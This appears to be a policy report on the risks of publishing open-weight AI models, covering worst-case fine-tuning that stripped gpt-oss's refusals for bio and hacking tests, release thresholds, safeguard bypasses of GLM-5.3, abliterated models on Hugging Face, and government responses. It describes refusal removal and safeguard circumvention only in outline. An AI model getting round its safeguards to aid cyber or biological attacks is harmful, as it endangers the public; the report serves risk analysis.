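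The team first gave the model extra training that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser and practised on material that experts had helped to prepare. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

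OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model reached the level the company calls "High", and whether it could do much that other open-weight models couldn't. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology training worked well, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two models scored about the same.

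After the hacking training, the model improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it wasted time, mishandled its tools or gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching source code in private might manage this, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

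OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either subject, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

The study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software and the model had fairly basic tools. But its comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and compared that worst-case version with ordinary versions of its competitors.

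Later models have made the reassuring result out of date. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro has completed whole simulated attacks. Those simulations differed from OpenAI's, but an open-weight model that sometimes succeeds is clearly a bigger worry than one that never did. The finding that hacking practice barely helps may also be out of date, because the model's main weakness in 2025 was handling long tasks of any kind, and newer models are much better at those. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

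The method is still useful, though few developers seem to use it. Outsiders can do some of the testing if they get access in time, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. But a test protects people only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result, and Moonshot was free to publish the weights regardless of the results.

### Deciding when to withhold the weights

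A developer that has tested the worst version of its model needs a rule for what to do next. Tse and colleagues propose one in the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026. Their rule has four parts: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year with the strength of society's defences.

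Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add filters or close accounts later. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the model or trains it to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
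| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, admit only approved users, or offer the model as a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The framework gives no way to add up the four parts, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept that people with different tolerances for risk will disagree. They also recommend lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. This saves effort on harmless releases, but it could become dangerous as closed models improve, since a model well behind the best may still be capable enough to hack into a company. They partly address this by telling developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

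The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Selected security companies first tested the model in controlled settings, other users got access later, and Z.ai released the weights last. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Early access to a model with these scores can be valuable, especially to defenders, who need to find flaws more than exploit them.

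But the public had the weights two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws but rarely enough to fix them everywhere. It was also too little time to build effective safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The framework's standard counts copies with their safeguards removed, so it is hard to see how GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone.

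Thresholds also do not stop developers who ignore them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own loses customers and prevents little harm.

### What withholding would cost

Some research on how models work requires access to their weights, and with that access outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company. People can adapt one to a language that the big developers neglect, and a new company can build on one without first spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer with its own copy keeps it even if the supplier raises prices, goes bankrupt or has to obey a foreign government.

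The economic value of open-weight AI is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI itself. They favour a tiered approach, in which developers share more as they show their models to be safer. Such a rule could leave most models unrestricted. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and nobody proposes withholding the small ones.

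The conflict between hindering attackers and helping defenders is greatest for the most capable models, because the skills that make a model dangerous are often the ones defenders want. Hugging Face could analyse its break-in quickly because GLM-5.2 was good at security work. Withholding a model like that would hinder some attackers, but it would also make defenders more dependent on closed models that sometimes refuse to help them.

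Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argues that the predicted harm has not appeared. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and investigators could easily have missed a model running on a private server.

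### Websites that distribute models

Once a model's weights are public, websites such as Hugging Face can still make dangerous versions harder to find. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker explains that people can dispute whether the ban covers a model with its refusals removed, because whoever removed them did not necessarily design it for any of those purposes.

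In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly advertised for attacks. In November the site still hosted another stripped version by the same creator, advertised less explicitly. It also hosted other models openly advertised for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face therefore did not seem to be consistently applying a rule based on how people describe their models, and a creator could satisfy such a rule by rewriting the description. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only that model.

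Image tools on Hugging Face raise similar doubts about enforcement. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Hugging Face could ban every model whose refusals someone has removed. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about intentions, but it would also affect researchers who study refusals and security workers frustrated by them. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. A less drastic rule would require people to identify themselves before downloading such models. Users must already accept conditions before downloading one version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but accepting them doesn't establish who the users are.

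Removing a model from a hosting site mainly affects people who would search the site and take whatever they found, and someone can upload the same file again under another name. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for tracing a copy to its original model. These could help a platform find re-uploads, but a determined person can defeat them.

Licences add little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

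### Companies that run open models for customers

Many people who use a large open-weight model lack the servers to run it, so they pay another company to do it. That company can check who its customers are, scan their requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. Tse and colleagues count these checks among the main controls left after a model is released. They could work against some real attacks, such as the malware that CERT-UA found in 2025, which depended on a model hosted by Hugging Face.

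But these companies are in a weaker position than the developer of a closed model. If one of them refuses a request, the customer can take it to a competitor that runs the same model and asks fewer questions, so strict monitoring by one company achieves little unless most others do the same. An attacker can also avoid these companies by renting bare servers and installing the model on them. There is also much less public evidence about how many attackers these companies catch than there is for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which publish regular reports.

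### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. It exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

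A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the law. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand. The law allows developers to publish the weights of a capable model but requires them to assess the danger first, which could lead a careful company to delay or withhold a release.

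Someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it under these rules if the changes significantly affect its abilities or its systemic risk. This could affect a company that sells a model with its guardrails removed in Europe, but it is unlikely to affect an anonymous uploader, because regulators would have to find that person first. Tse and colleagues add that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

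The United States has no comparable law for open weights. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind Biden's export rule for AI. Trump praised the removal of such constraints in an executive order in early June 2026, but about a week later his administration took its strongest action yet against an AI model.

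### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

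The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a reported method of getting past the models' safeguards, and it considered the problem minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported method, and the models returned on July 1.

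Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. Anyone in the world could download it, and it helped with exploit development without refusing. The American government's CAISI completed its assessment of the model on July 8, but the government had no way to withdraw it.

A government has much more control over a closed model made in its own country than over one whose weights have been published. One letter cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies. The episode also strengthens the argument for not depending on suppliers.

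GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, so downloading it did not give an attacker the abilities of Fable 5. Z.ai's release of the model therefore doesn't show that the order was pointless. There is also no reason to think the order caused the release, since nobody develops a model of that size in four days. It is unclear whether the order prevented any attacks. The models were unavailable for 19 days, too short a time to show much about the effects of a lasting restriction, and the government has published no evidence that criminals were using the reported technique.

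A lasting restriction on American models would give foreign customers a stronger reason to switch to Chinese ones. It could also limit distillation, though Chinese developers could continue their own research. Limits on chips might hinder them more. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to compete with the best American models. But GLM and Kimi models have caught up quickly in hacking, which suggests that such shortages have delayed Chinese developers by months at most.

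### Preparing for the models that are already out

Defenders can prepare without knowing who has an unprotected model or where it runs. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to get ready for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from attackers.

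One way to prepare is to give defenders a capable model first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from the public, offering it instead to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the dozens of participants. Participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The head start lasted about 20 weeks, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly good at building exploits.

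Early access helps many people who never use the model, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it. But Anthropic's figure is the number of flaws that participants found, and writing, testing and installing the fixes takes much longer. The programme also favours large companies. Much of the world's software depends on free components maintained by a few volunteers, who may struggle to handle a large number of reports. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to help secure such components.

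Installing fixes quickly has become more important. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unfixed flaws, because AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and attacking it. GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users had the update. Attackers have days to develop such an attack if an organisation installs updates automatically, but months if it waits for quarterly maintenance.

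Basic network security also seems to help. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded less often against better-secured networks and never against the best-secured one. The networks also differed in other ways, so it is unclear which precautions mattered most. The protection may not last, since OpenAI's newest closed models have already succeeded against the best-secured network. But a well-run organisation should do better than these results suggest, because its staff can notice an attack and disconnect a machine.

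Many organisations will do none of this, because they have no security staff or don't know that they are vulnerable. Authorities can sometimes act for them. Uren describes an international operation in June 2026 in which Dutch police removed attackers' hidden access from 14,971 websites. Uren also describes a court warrant that allowed Canada's intelligence service to clean infected routers and other devices. Such operations require time and legal permission, and they come after the break-in. But they can protect people who would never have installed the fix, whichever model the attacker used.
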